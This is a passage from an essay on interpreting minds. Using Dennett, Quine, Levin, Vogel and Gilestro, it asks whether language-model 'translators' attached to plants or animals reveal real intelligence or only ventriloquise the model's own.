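The length of a description also depends on the code used to write it. Dennett considers a code that gives each picture a name, such as "F". That name is much shorter than the picture's 900 dots, but the code would need names for all possible pictures, and most would be as long as the pictures themselves. A language model resembles an enormous codebook that the reader forgets to count as part of the description. Millhouse (2021) proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the system faithfully as having it. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do the interpreting.

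The chess computer made of squares does well on this measure because one scheme for reading its moves can work throughout the game. Putnam's rock does badly because the list of conditions for reading it grows with every step. A language model's account of a system is therefore more convincing when a much simpler reader can find the same pattern.

### Choosing the instrument

Levin, whose group worked on the xenobots and tadpoles, holds that estimates of intelligence reflect "the observer and their limitations" as much as the system. He arranges systems by how someone can change their behaviour. A clock needs a wrench, a thermostat needs a new setting, an animal can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. An experimenter places a system on this scale by comparing how well a method lets them predict and control the system with how much effort and knowledge the method requires.

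In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin says physics finds only mechanisms because physicists use voltmeters and rulers. "If you want to see minds," he says, "you have to use a mind." His best argument is the practical one that his group, he reports, discovered new abilities in living systems by applying methods from behavioural science outside the brain.

But a language model is more mind-like than any other instrument, and when people connect one to a flowerpot, it produces a character who worries. An observer using a language model may therefore find a mind that isn't there, which is the opposite of the error they may make with a voltmeter, where they could miss a real one.

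Levin's own scale can correct for this, because it counts the knowledge that goes in. The xenobots needed a separate language model to handle the English, so on that evidence they belong much closer to the thermostat than to the person. Levin also warns against attributing "hopes and dreams" to thermostats when this doesn't improve prediction or control.

Levin therefore has a good answer to Searle's worry about hurricanes. How observers choose to treat a hurricane doesn't determine whether rewarding it will work. Levin accepts that two observers with different tools may still reach different estimates of the same tissue.

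### The right moment for the wrong word

Suppose a plant's translator outputs "worried" when, and only when, the soil is below 15 percent moisture. It passes tests in which someone swaps the pots, waters the plant or unplugs the probe. A translator that output "bored" at exactly the same moments would pass too. The two words carry the same information about the soil, so testing whether the output depends on the soil can't show which word is better. The same problem arose with von Osten's horse, Hans. Hans correctly tapped nine times, but the questioner had the concept of nine, and Hans was only waiting for a head to move.

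In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that this problem affects all translation. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts", and pointing at the rabbit wouldn't help, because pointing at one is also pointing at the other. Either translation can fit everything the speakers do if the linguist adjusts the rest of the dictionary to match. Quine called this the *indeterminacy of translation*, and thought there was no fact about which translation is correct.

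Davidson did not find this alarming. As Dennett reports, he compared two such translations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the disagreement can be much more substantial. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well over many years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Even if Brown is right about this, Jones may be right on other occasions when Brown is wrong. Dennett argues that there may then be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs. But he doesn't think every theory is acceptable, because some can be defended only with one far-fetched excuse after another.

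The temperature comparison works well for the plant if the words are "dry" and "low in moisture", but "worried" implies more than either. People worry about things that haven't happened yet. If the plant could worry, a reliable sign of a coming drought should change its behaviour while the soil is still wet. An experimenter could test this by dimming the lights for an hour before every dry spell and checking whether the plant starts to close its pores when the lights dim. A positive result would count against "bored", but "worried", "prepared" and "conditioned" would all still fit. Experiments can rule out some words, but they may never leave only one.

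A related objection comes from biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things. Zengiaro (2025), in *For a semiotic of opacity*, argues that an animal's sign has meaning only within its *Umwelt*, the world as the animal perceives and acts in it. An AI system has no such world, so it can find patterns in recordings but can't interpret them. For example, male crickets call differently at different temperatures, and the female has to allow for this, but a translator working from sound alone would miss it.

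That is an excellent reason to record the temperature, but a weaker one to stop trying to find out what calls mean. Human biologists don't live in a vervet monkey's world either, and they still discovered which alarm call sends the monkeys up a tree. But Zengiaro is right that choosing an English word, such as "leopard" or "climb", can add a distinction that isn't in the call.

Steven Vogel's objection to speaking for nature would apply even if people knew exactly how animals perceive the world. In *The Silence of Nature*, Vogel (2006) argues that speaking means taking part in dialogue, where speakers make claims, others can question those claims, and speakers owe them reasons. He distinguishes translators, who speak for someone who could in principle step in and say "That isn't what I meant," from ventriloquists, who put words into the mouth of something that could never do so. When people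 speak for a mountain or a wolf, Vogel writes, "we do not even know what accuracy means here".

By this standard, the helpers in facilitated communication were bad translators, because the disabled person might one day disown the messages. A talking cactus is ventriloquism, because when someone asks it why it is thirsty, the language model supplies the reason. The dialogue is therefore with the model, even though the cactus may seem to satisfy Vogel's conditions by giving a reason when asked.

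Vogel's conclusion about accuracy is too sweeping if it covers every statement about a plant. "The soil is dry" is true or false whether or not the plant can speak, and he accepts that people can dispute third-person claims. His argument is strongest against statements that use "I" for the plant. He worries most about power, because a ventriloquist can make claims that nobody has to defend. When an Apache elder tells a moral tale as though the place were speaking, Vogel says, listeners can't challenge the place and may forget to challenge the elder.

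### When doubt becomes a trap

People can also be too quick to suspect that the intelligence on display is someone else's. Gilestro, who studies insect cognition at Imperial College London, calls one such error the *mimicry trap*. Someone decides beforehand that a certain kind of being can't have an ability, then dismisses whatever it does as imitation, instinct or contamination, even something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else.

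His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. Printers refused to publish her poems in 1772 because they didn't believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro concludes that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. (He stresses that he is comparing the form of the error, not the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything in debates about AI.)

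Bumblebees have met similar resistance. In a 2017 experiment, bees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the other bee move. A bee that was only copying would have rolled the distant one.

Gilestro sets three conditions for fair doubt. The doubter has to name a test that someone could run, accept the same result as evidence in a human or an animal, and fix the standard before seeing the outcome. Pfungst's card test met all three. Anyone would accept that a child who passed it could read numbers, and Hans could have passed it too. Von Osten's supporters broke the third condition when they blamed each failure on the horse's mood, so believers can make much the same mistake as sceptics.

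The word "contamination" is also used both for what a system learned before a test and for answers it receives during the test. Prior learning may give a system a real ability, as years of study do for a mathematician, but repeating an answer it was just given doesn't demonstrate any. Gilestro accepts checks for overlap between test questions and training data, but objects to critics who dismiss every result without checking. He cites an AI agent built on Google's Gemini that found apparently new solutions to five of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. Human mathematicians verified the solutions, and copying is a poor explanation for them if none were previously known.

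Suppose a critic suspects that a whale translator invents everything. To make the doubt fair, the critic could name a specific source for the words, such as boat noise, and ask the researchers to remove it. The critic should also agree in advance on a playback result that would count in the translator's favor, and choose a test that a good translator can pass. If the whales then respond as the translation predicts and the critic replies that they only seem to be communicating, the critic has to explain what would count as real communication.

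If Gilestro is right that systems built on language models are intelligent, a talking cactus does put real intelligence on display, but that intelligence belongs to the language model. His defence of language models is not evidence that the cactus is intelligent, so people can accept it and still doubt the plant's intelligence.

### Which disagreements change the experiment?

Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so no test of those answers could settle his disagreement with defenders of the systems reply. Whether to call QUEEN or Leela the chess player is also mostly a choice of description once everyone knows how well each plays alone. The same is true of choosing between two translations that lead to identical predictions in every situation anyone can arrange.

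Other disagreements should change how experiments are done. If abilities can spread or move, as in the flatworms, experimenters need to remove parts in combination as well as singly, and test again after the system has had time to recover. If Dennett is right, they should test whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals predicts what the system does better than a plain mechanical one, and keep it only if it does. If Levin is right, they shouldn't declare a tissue incapable after trying one signal. They should also try rewards and repeated training, with a control tissue that receives the same signals in random order.

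The idea of the extended mind suggests a way to test whether a plant and its translator form one mind, which is to swap in a different language model. Otto, who relies on his notebook to remember things, would be lost with someone else's. If the plant relied on its translator in the same way, the swap should disrupt what the plant does, and not only how the replies sound. For a basil plant on a table, it is hard to see what the plant would do differently.

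Vogel's argument affects how people present the results. A display could read "The soil is at 11 percent, and the model recommends watering tonight" and name a person who will answer questions about it. At a policy meeting about the River Roding, Superflux's name would appear beside the choice of subjects instead of the river's.
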